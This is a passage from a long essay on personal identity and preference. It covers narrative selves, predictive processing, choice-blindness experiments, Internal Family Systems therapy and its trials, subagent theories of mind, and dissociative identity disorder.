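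On this view, the smoker's resolution could be more fully hers than her craving if it fits better with the rest of her life. But more than one story could fit the facts. At breakfast she might tell one about a mother who finally quits, and at nine she might tell another about a woman who has never let anyone tell her what to do.

Galen Strawson objected in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that some people don't experience their lives as stories and live perfectly well. He says he is one of them. He knows he has a past, but he doesn't feel that the self he is now was there. Schechtman can answer that he still has an implicit story, because he can explain what he did yesterday and why. Strawson responds that if even the planning involved in making coffee counts as a narrative, the theory is trivial. His account of his own experience is only one man's report, but he seems right that the theory must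 either exclude some ordinary people or require very little of them.

Margo's case raises a similar difficulty, because she enjoys her sandwiches but cannot tell much of a life story. Schechtman later broadened her account to include infants and people with dementia. Dennett's account avoids the problem, because an observer can look for a centre of gravity in anyone's behaviour.

### The brain's model of itself

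The third view starts with perception. On the traditional picture, signals from the eyes travel inward and the brain gradually builds an image out of them. According to a theory called predictive processing, the brain is always predicting its sensory input, and mainly passes inward the difference between prediction and signal, the prediction error. In a simple case it revises its estimate like this:

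new estimate = old estimate + w × (signal − old estimate)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable the signal is. Suppose a woman expects her tea to be 60°C and her tongue signals 50°C. If w is 0.2, the new estimate is 58°C. If w is 0.9, it is 51°C.

The brain also receives signals from inside the body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach, and one way to predict them is to model a single lasting thing that causes them. Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has a self, only this model, and that people take themselves to be what it represents because they can't recognise it as a model. Jakob Hohwy and John Michael (2017) think the model represents real causes hidden within the organism. Anil Seth, in *Being You* (2021), holds that the model's most basic layer predicts the state of the body to keep the body alive.

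Some people who have taken psychedelic drugs report that their sense of self dissolved while their experience continued. Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans (2017) infer from these reports that the brain uses the idea of a simple, unchanging self to tie together information that matters to the organism. They think the idea is false but useful.

The fact that the brain models a self doesn't show that there is no self, just as a map of a town doesn't show that there is no town. Even if the inner self it models doesn't exist, the human being certainly does. Metzinger's denial of selves is close to Parfit's denial of souls, and Parfit still thought that people exist.

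### Preferences as expectations

Some neuroscientists, led by Karl Friston, extend the theory to action and call the result active inference. A researcher interviewed in Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* explains it with a cup of tea. If a man expects to be holding a cup but his hand is empty, his brain registers a prediction error, which he can remove by changing the expectation or by picking up the cup. To produce the movement, the brain works out which muscle positions are most likely, given that he will soon be holding the cup.

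On its own, this would only make people seek out predictable surroundings. The theory therefore adds "fixed priors", which are expectations that evidence doesn't revise (w = 0 in the formula above). If the brain expects a body temperature of 37°C and the signal is 36°C, the expectation stays at 37°C, and the error disappears only when the body warms up. Kulveit suggests that evolution fixed a few of these expectations and that people learn the rest. Someone who has learned to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors will pick one up on the way out.

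In formal versions, preferring one outcome to another means giving it a higher prior probability, and its utility is the logarithm of that probability. If the smoker's priors give an evening without cigarettes a probability of 0.8 and an evening with them 0.2, the utility of the first is higher by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.4. Because any set of probabilities puts the outcomes in a single order, this method assumes that she has one ranking at a time. It doesn't explain why that ranking changes by nine o'clock.

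Filan objects that beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires lead people to change the world. If the man only needed to see a cup where he expected one, he could look at a picture of a cup. A defender could reply that the man also expects to feel the cup's warmth and taste the tea.

The smoker is harder for active inference to explain. At breakfast she expects to smoke that evening, which is why she gives her cigarettes away. If preferring something were just expecting it, she would prefer to smoke. Supporters of the theory can separate her forecast from her fixed priors, but those priors then play the same role as desires, and calling them expectations explains little. Kulveit himself thinks "fixed prior" is an unfortunate term and regards the theory as unfinished. The theory is more convincing about cases like Ainslie's Saturday drinker, whose expectation of staying sober helps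 him stay sober.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

If people work out what they want partly by interpreting their own behaviour, misleading them about what they did should be able to change what they think they want. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph that the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

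People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Counting every later claim to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26 percent, and it was no higher when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and his colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness."

Most people explained the choice they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as a real one. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation, and some split-brain patients produce them too. A few people, however, gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the substituted photograph.

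Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Noticing without saying so

People may notice a swap and keep quiet about it. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) staged a computer fault halfway through an experiment with faces. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed it either confidently or ineptly. At the next swap, 44 percent of those who had seen the inept repair said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11 percent of those who had seen the confident repair. The difference had shrunk by the last swap. Marchant and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which detection rose from 33 to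 80 percent when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had chosen.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) is a more serious challenge. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they hadn't reported, and they rarely picked an unchanged trial. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures they didn't mention. Ten people had said nothing throughout, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

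In the second experiment, which used faces, people later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they hadn't reported. They may have missed the rest, or they may have noticed them and forgotten, since they also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported. The original 13 percent almost certainly understates how many people notice, though nobody knows by how much.

### How long the changes last

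If people notice a swap but say nothing, that can't easily explain why their later choices change. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose twice between the same pairs of faces. Without a swap, people repeated their first choice 93 percent of the time. They did so only 57 percent of the time after a swap, and 44 percent when they hadn't detected it. After an undetected swap, then, they were slightly more likely to pick the face they had first rejected than the one they had chosen.

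Political opinions can also shift. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered 113 people's answers to a survey so that they favoured the opposing coalition. People corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain. Afterwards, 10 percent switched from one coalition to the other and 19 percent went from a firm intention to being undecided. The researchers measured this the same day, so some people may have changed back before they voted. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. People there were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

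The best evidence on duration comes from Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, and moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. People corrected about half of these. A week later, they answered the same questions again, still unaware of the trick. These are the proportions of answers that were then on the opposite side from the person's original one:

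| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 41% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 8% |
| Never altered | 12% | 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they had held less confidently, and such opinions probably change more often anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with the unaltered ones is fairer. The figures are then about 26 percent against 12 percent in the first experiment and 27 percent against 17 percent in the second, which is still a real difference after a week.

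Explaining an opinion can help create it. A few minutes after accepting an altered answer, people who had only confirmed it had moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale, while those who had also explained it had moved about 30.

### Chater's flat mind

The psychologist Nick Chater, who worked on the experiment with repeated choices, argues in *The Mind is Flat* that the brain invents motives and preferences in the moment, and that this is why they are so unstable. Blackmore and Troscianko explain in *Out with Folk Psychology, In with What* (2019) that he builds on research into vision. People feel that they see a whole scene in detail, but they can miss large changes to it. Chater thinks that the sense of having a store of hidden desires is a similar illusion. He compares real people to Anna Karenina, about whom there are no facts except those that Tolstoy supplies. Collins,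 in *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, quotes him as writing that nobody "has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires".

The experiments don't support a claim that strong. When nobody interfered, people repeated 93 percent of their choices between faces. They might have remembered those answers for a few minutes, but memory is less likely to explain why more than 80 percent of unaltered political opinions stayed on the same side for a week. People were also more likely to correct alterations to opinions they held confidently. Something must persist between occasions to produce these patterns.

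Chater thinks people are fairly consistent because the brain improvises by drawing on memories of earlier improvisations, and so follows precedents. But this means that the brain does store something. In *The Mind Is Flat*, a review of Chater's book, Bekinschtein objects that "my memories form my desires". If a woman's memories reliably lead her to choose tea over coffee, most philosophers would say that she prefers tea, whatever form the memories take in her brain.

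A more modest version of Chater's claim is plausible. People probably don't carry around a complete ranking of options, and when their memories and feelings don't settle a question, they make up an answer and may later treat it as one they had all along. Joe in the cafeteria seems to do this. The smoker at nine is a less likely example, because her craving starts before anyone asks her about it, and if her friend handed her something other than a cigarette, she would not explain why she had wanted it.

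### Whether making a preference counts as having one

If the smoker does construct her self as she goes along, her friend might conclude that no part of her had a settled view about tonight's cigarette before she spoke, so neither of her requests can misreport what she really wanted. Or he might conclude that constructing a view is how people come to hold preferences. A couple may have no idea where they want to live until they talk it over, but once they settle on the coast, they really do prefer it. They make plans around it and are disappointed if the house sale falls through.

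The couple's case favours the second conclusion, at least for preferences that take some thought. Pain and enjoyment matter without any such construction, as they do for a baby or Margo. If the smoker's story about quitting doesn't come true, the disappointment is hers, as is the discomfort of her craving.

If people make some of their preferences, it matters how they make them. Strandberg's participants came to hold some opinions because they falsely believed they had already expressed them. They still held those opinions a week later, but learning about the trick gave them a good reason to reconsider. The couple has no such reason, because nobody misled them about what they had said.

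The friend could try the same trick at nine o'clock by telling the smoker that she had sworn at breakfast to give up smoking for good, when she had only asked him to keep the packet for one evening. If she believed him and began to explain why, she might start to want to quit, and might still want to next week. But he would have deceived her about her own decision. He can instead remind her accurately of what she said and ask why she said it. That may also strengthen her resolution, and it leaves her free to say she has changed her mind.

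## Parts of the mind in therapy and in subagent theories

The friend can ask the smoker why she resolved to quit. A therapist who practises Internal Family Systems (IFS) would also have her ask what the craving is trying to do for her. Richard Schwartz, a family therapist, developed IFS in the 1980s while treating people with eating disorders. They described parts of themselves that argued like relatives, and he concluded that every mind contains a family of parts, each with its own feelings, beliefs and aims. In *No Bad Parts* (2021) he insists that this is literally true, so in his view people contain subagents.

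### Exiles, managers, firefighters and the Self

IFS sorts parts by the job they do.

- **Exiles** carry pain, shame or fear, usually from childhood, and the rest of the mind keeps them out of awareness.
- **Managers** try to stop that pain from surfacing by planning, criticising and keeping everything under control.
- **Firefighters** act once the pain has surfaced, and numb it with whatever works fast, such as drink, food or a cigarette.

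In Internal Family Systems, managers and firefighters are both protectors. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) describes the Self, which is not a part, as a core consciousness with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and courage. Practitioners believe that everyone is born with it.

Treatment has two phases, unblending and unburdening. Suppose the smoker begins with the tightness in her chest that comes before a cigarette. The therapist asks how she feels towards it, and she says she hates it. IFS attributes this answer to another part, the manager that made the breakfast resolution and calls her weak whenever she breaks it. The therapist has her ask this part to stand aside, and repeats the question until she feels curious about the craving instead. Practitioners take her curiosity as a sign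 that the Self is present.

She then imagines asking the craving what it fears would happen if she didn't smoke, and she remembers being nine years old and waiting for her father, who didn't come home. So the craving is a firefighter, and the girl is an exile. The protectors have to calm down before the smoker can approach the girl, as a therapist explains to Hlavinka (2024) in *Breaking down to not break down*. Once they agree, she pictures the girl, listens to her, takes her out of the house and helps her let go of the belief that nobody will ever come. Then she returns to the protectors and offers them other work. The firefighter, for example, might tell her when she needs company.

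Unlike economists who side with the planner, an IFS therapist would advise the friend against taking either side, because the breakfast resolution comes from a manager, which has no more authority than the craving. The therapist would also expect hiding the packet to do little, since the firefighter could turn to wine. But this account leaves out nicotine. If Robinson and Berridge are right about sensitisation, a smoker can crave cigarettes for years even when the craving isn't protecting a lonely child.

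### Other therapies that use parts

Schema therapy, which the psychologist Jeffrey Young developed, describes *modes*, such as the vulnerable child, the punitive parent and the healthy adult. A mode is a temporary state, so a patient can have many modes and still be one person. In ego-state therapy, John and Helen Watkins often used hypnosis to speak with a patient's "ego states", which they thought differed only in degree from the alters of dissociative identity disorder. Two-chair work, which comes from Gestalt therapy, assumes the least of the three, because it requires only that a patient can voice both sides of a conflict. She speaks as her own critic in one chair, then moves to the other to answer.

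### Trials of Internal Family Systems

IFS became popular before anyone had tested it much. In *Internal Family Systems*, Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024) counted 45,764 therapists on the *Psychology Today* website who mentioned using IFS, but found only three studies that gave it some support.

Shadick, Sowell and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized controlled trial of an internal family systems-based psychotherapeutic intervention*, assigned 39 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of IFS and 40 to a control group that received educational leaflets by post. By the end, the IFS group had improved more in physical function and in overall pain, with a difference in pain of about 15 points on a visual scale. A year later, they still reported less joint pain and fewer depressive symptoms, but there was no lasting difference in anxiety. Patients rated all of these outcomes themselves,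 knowing whether they had received therapy or leaflets. Rheumatologists who didn't know which group a patient was in found no lasting improvement in disease activity. Months of attention from a therapist could probably account for much of the difference in how patients felt.

In *The Efficacy of Internal Family Systems Therapy in the Treatment of Depression* (2017), Haddock, Weiler and colleagues compared IFS with two established treatments, cognitive behavioural therapy and interpersonal therapy, in 37 depressed female college students. Depression fell in both the IFS group and the control group, with no significant difference between them. But the trial was too small to show that IFS works as well as the other treatments. A summary by the IFS Institute, which trains therapists in the method, gives group sizes of 17 and 15, enough to reliably detect only a very large difference, of about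 one standard deviation. Other differences between the groups might have hidden an advantage for IFS. Four of the five IFS therapists had practised it for less than a year, and more than half of the control group took antidepressants, while nobody in the IFS group did.

The most dramatic result concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). IFS Institute's *Internal Family Systems (IFS) Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) among Survivors* describes a study in which seventeen adults who had suffered several kinds of childhood trauma received sixteen 90-minute sessions. *Internal Family Systems (IFS) Treatment for PTSD and Comorbid Conditions*, by Hodgdon, Anderson and colleagues, appears to report the same study. It found that 12 of the 13 people with PTSD who finished no longer met the criteria for the disorder, and it gives an effect size of 4.46. Effects that large are extremely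 rare in psychotherapy. The study had no control group, and Schwartz was one of its authors.

A later trial did have a demanding control. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with PTSD to an online IFS programme or a nature-based stress reduction course. Both had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. PTSD symptoms fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, calls the nature course an "attention placebo", meaning it was supposed to provide everything except the active ingredient. With 30 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit from working with parts.

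IFS patients did attend more sessions and were more satisfied, which the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone* emphasises. This matters in treating PTSD because many patients drop out. The institute's partner foundation paid for the trial.

Other recent studies had no control group. Ally and colleagues followed 30 patients in the same programme after a clinic adopted it, and PTSD symptoms fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, or nine points on an 80-point scale. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to the smoker. It tested a 12-week version on only ten people with both PTSD and a substance use disorder, and their cravings declined week by week.

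### Harm and suggestion

Brownstone and colleagues worry most about patients who have trouble telling what is real. Researchers have excluded people with psychosis from IFS studies, but therapists seem to use IFS with them. Inviting such patients to split themselves into characters could worsen their condition. Specialists in complex trauma usually aim instead to integrate a patient's dissociated experiences. Former patients have sued IFS practitioners, claiming that therapy gave them false memories.

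Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* retells a case from *New York Magazine*. In 2011 a family sent their teenage daughter to Castlewood, a residential centre in Missouri, for an eating disorder. Four months later she said that her father and his friends had been sexually assaulting her since she was four. At a court hearing she appeared to act out different characters, whom she called managers, firefighters and protectors. IFS Institute's *Response to New York Magazine Article* says that the alleged conduct at Castlewood went against IFS principles, and that IFS does not accept recovered memories as fact without corroborating evidence. This is a sensible rule for therapists, but it may not stop a patient from believing what she has vividly imagined.

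We can't tell from one clinic how often IFS does harm. Ally and colleagues recorded no adverse events among their 30 patients, but that sample is too small to reveal rare ones.

The cases raise the question of where the parts come from. Astral Codex Ten's *What Is Going On In IFS?* explains that patients are supposed to discover their parts, not invent them. A therapist might tell a man to look inside for the part that is sabotaging his relationship. He finds a snake called Sabby, who says she has been protecting him from heartbreak. But the instruction already assumed that a part was sabotaging the relationship. If the man is in a trance-like state and wants to cooperate, it isn't surprising that he finds one. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely explain choices they never made, so his feeling of having discovered Sabby is weak evidence that she existed before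 he looked.

Doubting the model may not count against it either. In *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy*, McAllen (2025) describes telling Schwartz about being sceptical of IFS. Schwartz responded by asking the reporter to focus on the scepticism, as he might with a patient. If every doubt can become material for a session, patients will find it hard to tell their therapist that they don't have parts.

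Researchers could test whether parts exist before therapy by having two therapists interview the same patients separately, without knowing each other's findings. If both found the same part in a patient, such as a snake, that would be some evidence that the part existed before therapy, provided the patient wasn't just remembering the first interview. If one therapist practised Internal Family Systems (IFS) and the other schema therapy, and each found only the characters their own training describes, suggestion would be the better explanation.

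### How a false model can help

Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy could help patients even if its theory of parts is wrong. Sailors navigated successfully for centuries by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turned around the earth, because their method depended only on where the stars appear in the sky.

Ally and colleagues describe unburdening as a form of imaginal exposure, in which a patient deliberately brings a traumatic memory to mind. Exposure is a standard part of PTSD treatment under other names. Someone who says "part of me hates this" may also get a little distance from the hatred, and someone who pictures herself as a frightened child may find it easier to be kind to herself. In the same study, the patients whose self-compassion and distance from their thoughts increased most also tended to have the largest drop in PTSD symptoms. The study can't show which change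 caused the other, but neither requires a second agent in the patient's mind.

Much of the benefit may come from things that most therapies share, such as a sympathetic listener and the expectation of getting better. The review *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* found that group treatments did much better than waiting lists or minimal attention, but not significantly better than other active treatments. The result of the trial by Joss and colleagues fits this pattern. So even good evidence that IFS helps patients would be only weak evidence that they contain parts.

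### Minsky's society and Sotala's subagents

Theories of subagents also have a source outside therapy. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which has a mind of its own. A child playing with blocks has a process called Builder, which relies on simpler ones that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Another process, Wrecker, knocks towers down. Both serve a larger process, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict for long, Play weakens relative to Eat and Sleep, and the child goes to find food.

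Minsky also explained self-control. When he was struggling to stay awake over a problem, he imagined that a rival professor was about to solve it, and his anger kept him working. He described this as Work exploiting Anger to hold off Sleep. Work can't simply switch Sleep off, and Minsky thought this was good, because people who could suppress sleep or hunger at will might easily kill themselves.

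The writer Kaj Sotala connected this tradition with IFS in *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of online essays he began in 2019. He imagines designing a robot that has to avoid disasters. It would store what happened just before it was last badly damaged, plan to stay away from similar situations, and have emergency routines in case danger came close anyway. The planning does a manager's job, the emergency routines do a firefighter's, and the stored memory resembles an exile, though nothing in the robot needs to be a little person.

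Sotala combines this with the global workspace theory of consciousness, on which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to put information into a shared workspace, where the rest of the brain can use it. On his account, weakness of will occurs when the process behind a person's considered judgement loses this competition. At nine, the smoker's judgement that she shouldn't smoke competes with the impulse to smoke for control of what she does next. Smoking has brought her quick relief thousands of times, while quitting has never yet brought her any benefit. That would explain why repeating arguments she already accepts doesn't help.

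### Whether goals take turns

Critics who draw on computational neuroscience object that these processes don't plan, so no part of the smoker is working out how to defeat another part. They argue that planning several steps ahead requires the global workspace, which can handle only one plan at a time. Goals therefore take turns. While the smoker works out which shop is open, she uses all her planning ability to get a cigarette, and an hour later she may use all of it for her children. Between plans, goals do compete in parallel, but only through associations. The thought of a cigarette brings relief and the thought of her promise brings discomfort, so her attention drifts from one to the other.

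Defenders of subagent theories reply that people deceive themselves. A man may constantly correct his colleagues, telling himself that he cares about accuracy, when he is really after status. His wish for status seems to hide from him, as if one goal were scheming against another. The critics answer that he only needs to have learned that examining his motives feels bad. His attention then slides away from them, and this habit can be very effective without any planning or reasoning.

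Taking turns can even produce behaviour that looks like a plot. Someone who is trying to save money but wants a pizza may hurry to order it before he has time to think about the price. In those seconds, he himself is scheming to get the pizza against the interests of his later self, who will see the bill, and he may then forget that he did it.

Defenders also reply that the critics underestimate how much goes on in the background. A man who stays up too late may be tired, want tomorrow to go well, and be putting off sleep because he dreads tomorrow. All three seem to influence him at once. But the critics can accept this, because drives can influence a decision in parallel without planning anything. Some defenders describe the workspace as a throne for which subagents compete, which narrows the disagreement to how intelligent the subagents are.

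The critics seem to have the stronger case, although they admit that their evidence is indirect. If a part could plan without the workspace, giving a person a long number to remember should not disrupt the part's plans. The experiment with chocolate cake and fruit salad gave people numbers to remember, but taking the cake required no planning. Nobody seems to have shown that a person can carry out two conflicting multi-step plans at the same time. Sotala himself acknowledges that many subagents could be the same general program acting on contradictory beliefs or goals, and says he doesn't know how to test this.

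### A part and the three tests

As IFS therapists describe it, the smoker's firefighter does well on the three tests. It has protected the girl for decades, would switch to wine if there were no cigarettes, and fears what would happen if it failed.

The first test also requires the firefighter's ends to be distinct from those of the rest of the person. That is hard to meet in IFS, because practitioners believe that every part means well and is trying to protect the person. If so, the firefighter and the woman both want to keep her from being overwhelmed by an old grief, and they disagree only about the method. On the second test, if goals take turns, then the woman finds the wine, rather than the firefighter.

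As for the third, the grief is painful, but the person feeling it is a grown woman. The nine-year-old now exists only as an earlier stage of her. When a session ends with the firefighter giving up its job, therapists report that it is relieved, and nobody suggests that the patient has wronged it by taking away its purpose. They would be much more concerned about persuading an actual person to give up their life's work.

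### What the Self is

The research supports only the view that the Self is a state people are sometimes in, not the view that it is something they contain. Ally and colleagues used questionnaires to measure how kindly patients treated themselves and how far they could step back from their thoughts, which are attitudes of a whole person. If the Self is the smoker when she is calm, curious and kind, then there is only one person, and the parts are moods and habits she can learn to notice.

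Schwartz means something more than this, since he thinks the Self is present even when parts hide it. His Self resembles the rational agent that Infante and colleagues found in behavioural economics, except that it is compassionate instead of consistent. On this reading, IFS divides the person into many parts and then puts a single person back in charge of them. The healthy adult mode in schema therapy is similar, and *Positive constructs in schema therapy* (2026) recommends further work to clarify what that mode is.

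Therapists also identify the Self in a way that makes it good by definition. They attribute the smoker's curiosity about her craving to the Self, but her hatred of it to a part. Her anger could never count as the Self's, however justified it was. Newman and colleagues found that observers tend to see a person's true self in whatever the observers consider good, and IFS uses this tendency as a method for identifying the Self.

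Suppose the smoker completes the process, feels calm and curious, and decides she would still like a cigarette. A therapist could accept this as her decision, as one might with the woman of ninety who thinks smoking is worth the risk. Or the therapist could suspect that a firefighter is posing as the Self, and keep looking. In that case the therapist has decided what a calm person would want and is attributing that judgment to the smoker's Self.

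## Dissociative identity and split brains

People with dissociative identity disorder (DID), which psychiatrists used to call multiple personality disorder, report distinct identities, or alters, which may have their own names and ages and may disagree about food, clothes or even whether to stay alive. A smoker who calls her craving a firefighter still remembers her promise at breakfast and says that she made it, whereas someone with DID may say that another person made the promise. If any part of a person has preferences of its own, an alter seems the most likely to.

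### How psychiatrists diagnose it

To diagnose dissociative identity disorder, the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires two or more distinct personality states, with marked breaks in the person's sense of self and of control over her actions. She must also have recurrent memory gaps that ordinary forgetting can't explain, and her symptoms must distress her or disrupt her life. The diagnosis doesn't apply if the symptoms are explained by drugs, another medical condition or an accepted religious practice.

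The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, is less strict about memory loss, treating amnesia as typical but not essential. Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*. They add that a clinician can diagnose the disorder without seeing one identity replace another, because the standard interviews rely on the patient's own description.

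### Trauma or social learning

According to the trauma model, a child who suffers repeated abuse, often from people she depends on, copes by keeping those experiences apart from the rest of her life. She later has some identities that handle work and family and others that hold the memories of abuse. The best evidence for this model is that dissociation and abuse go together. *Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder* cites a meta-analysis that found strong associations between dissociation and abuse by caregivers. Between 81 and 100 percent of patients with dissociative identity disorder also have PTSD. But most patients describe their childhoods decades later, and researchers can rarely check what happened.

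The rival, sociocognitive model holds that distressed and suggestible people learn from films, books and therapists to interpret their changing moods as separate identities. The psychologist Nicholas Spanos thought a patient needs only a few rules, such as acting like someone else whenever the therapist gives a signal. Supporters of this model don't deny that the patients are ill.

Suggestible people do report more dissociative symptoms. The shortage of child patients also fits this model. Most adult patients say their symptoms began between five and eight, according to Bachrach and Huntjens (2025) in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*. Yet the German psychiatric hospitals that Roepke and colleagues surveyed recorded 381 cases with DID as the main diagnosis in 2023, none in a child under 15. Specialists reply that clinicians overlook most cases. *Guidelines for Treating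 Dissociative Identity Disorder in Adults, Third Revision* (2011), from the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation, quotes an estimate that only 6 percent of patients show the disorder openly most of the time.

Both models could be partly right, since abuse might make someone vulnerable and a therapist's expectations might then shape her symptoms. Neither origin would settle whether alters have preferences. An alter's wishes, even if a therapist had helped to create them, could be as real as the couple's wish to live on the coast.

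### Brain scans of patients and imitators

Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Fact or Factitious*, tested whether healthy people could imitate dissociative identity disorder. They compared 11 patients with 18 healthy women instructed to act out two identities, one neutral and one traumatised. In each identity, participants listened to accounts of a neutral memory and a painful one while the researchers measured their heart rate, blood pressure and blood flow in the brain. The patients' reactions differed between identities in ways that the volunteers, including those prone to fantasy, didn't reproduce. *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder* reports that actors have also failed to reproduce differences between patients' identities.

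Reinders and colleagues went too far in concluding that dissociative identity disorder doesn't have a sociocultural origin. Under the sociocognitive model, troubled people come to believe in their identities over time, so the model isn't refuted if healthy volunteers can't produce the same reactions on request. The volunteers also had no history of trauma, so their painful memories were hardly comparable to the patients'. And many studies reuse the same samples of 11 or 32 patients, so there is less evidence than the number of papers suggests.

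The scans are even weaker evidence of how many people are present. ISSTD notes that patients' bodies change more between identities than imitators' bodies do, but don't show the reproducible differences found between individuals. One person's brain also works very differently when she is terrified than when she is calm.

### What one identity knows about another

Memory is a better test, because separate people can't normally remember each other's experiences. In an early experiment by the psychologist Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues, patients learned a list of words, switched to an identity that reported no memory of doing so, and learned a second list. When they tried to recall the second list, they also recalled words from the first.

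Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested memory for personal details, such as a best friend's name or a favourite food, because defenders of amnesia could dismiss word lists as trivial. Each patient answered questions as an identity that remembered trauma and again as one that didn't. Two weeks later, in the second identity, she had to press "yes" for three words she had just memorised and "no" for everything else. People are slower to say no to a word that means something to them. Nine patients took an average of 462 milliseconds to reject irrelevant words, 491 for the current identity's details and 487 for the other identity's details, which they had claimed not to know.

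With so few patients, even the delay for their own details could have been due to chance. A brief delay also doesn't prove that a patient could consciously recall the information. *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) provides clearer evidence. Twelve patients heard one story in one identity and another story in a second identity, then returned to the first for a test. The researchers compared them with 14 people pretending to have DID, and with others who heard only one story or heard both without pretending. The table gives the average proportion of sentences that each group recognised.

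| | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67% | 35% |
| People pretending to have DID | 83% | 1% |
| People who heard only the first story | 86% | 2% |
| People who heard both stories | 84% | 88% |

The patients knew too much about the second story to have been amnesic, but they admitted to knowing far more of it than the pretenders did. Marsh and colleagues suggest that patients may perceive a memory loss they don't have. Bachrach and Huntjens propose that patients' beliefs about memory, such as the fear that remembering would make them lose control, stop them from retrieving what they know. The gap between 67 and 35 percent is consistent with a partial memory barrier, but not with two completely separate memories.

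If the smoker gave her friend a different name at nine and said she knew nothing about any promise, he shouldn't accuse her of lying, since she might believe what she said. He also shouldn't assume he is talking to someone who wasn't there at breakfast.

### The case for several persons

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that a person is whatever deliberates from a single point of view and is committed to making its beliefs and aims fit together. On her view, one human being contains two persons if two alters each reason from their own aims and can argue with each other instead of merely getting in each other's way. Her definition also counts some groups as persons, which makes it more useful for deciding who is acting than for deciding who can suffer.

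In *First Person Plural* (1991), Stephen Braude describes alters in terms of their experience, as distinct centres of self-awareness that each take some thoughts and feelings to be their own and others to be somebody else's. But he also thinks a single underlying subject is needed to explain why alters share a language and many skills.

Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argue in *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989) that if an ordinary self is a kind of spokesman for many processes in the brain, a brain could have more than one such spokesman. They require, among other things, that each spokesman's access to the others' memories be about as indirect as one person's access to another's mind. The patients in the experiments do poorly by that standard, because they recognised much of a story they said they had never heard.

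### The case for one disordered person

Valerie Hardcastle and Owen Flanagan argue in *Multiplex vs. Multiple Selves* (1999) that alters have too much in common to be separate selves. Most people behave differently with their parents than with their friends, and on this view someone with DID has the same kind of many-sided self, with sharper breaks between the sides. Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews, in *The Unity and Disunity of Agency* (2003), also see a single person, but one whose ability to direct her life over time has broken down. An alter who wants to become a doctor, for example, needs the other alters to attend lectures on the days they are in control.

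This is close to Korsgaard's argument that one body and one life require one agent. Someone can need to be one agent without being one, just as a badly run state can need unity and lack it. But that need, together with the shared memories, makes the single-person account more plausible.

Alters still do better on the three tests than an ordinary part such as a firefighter. Patients describe alters that keep the same distinctive aims for years, which would satisfy the first test. On adapted action, ISSTD describes patients in whom one identity appears to trust the therapist while others work to sabotage the treatment. It is less clear that an alter does this by itself, because the patient may be drawing on knowledge she gained in other states.

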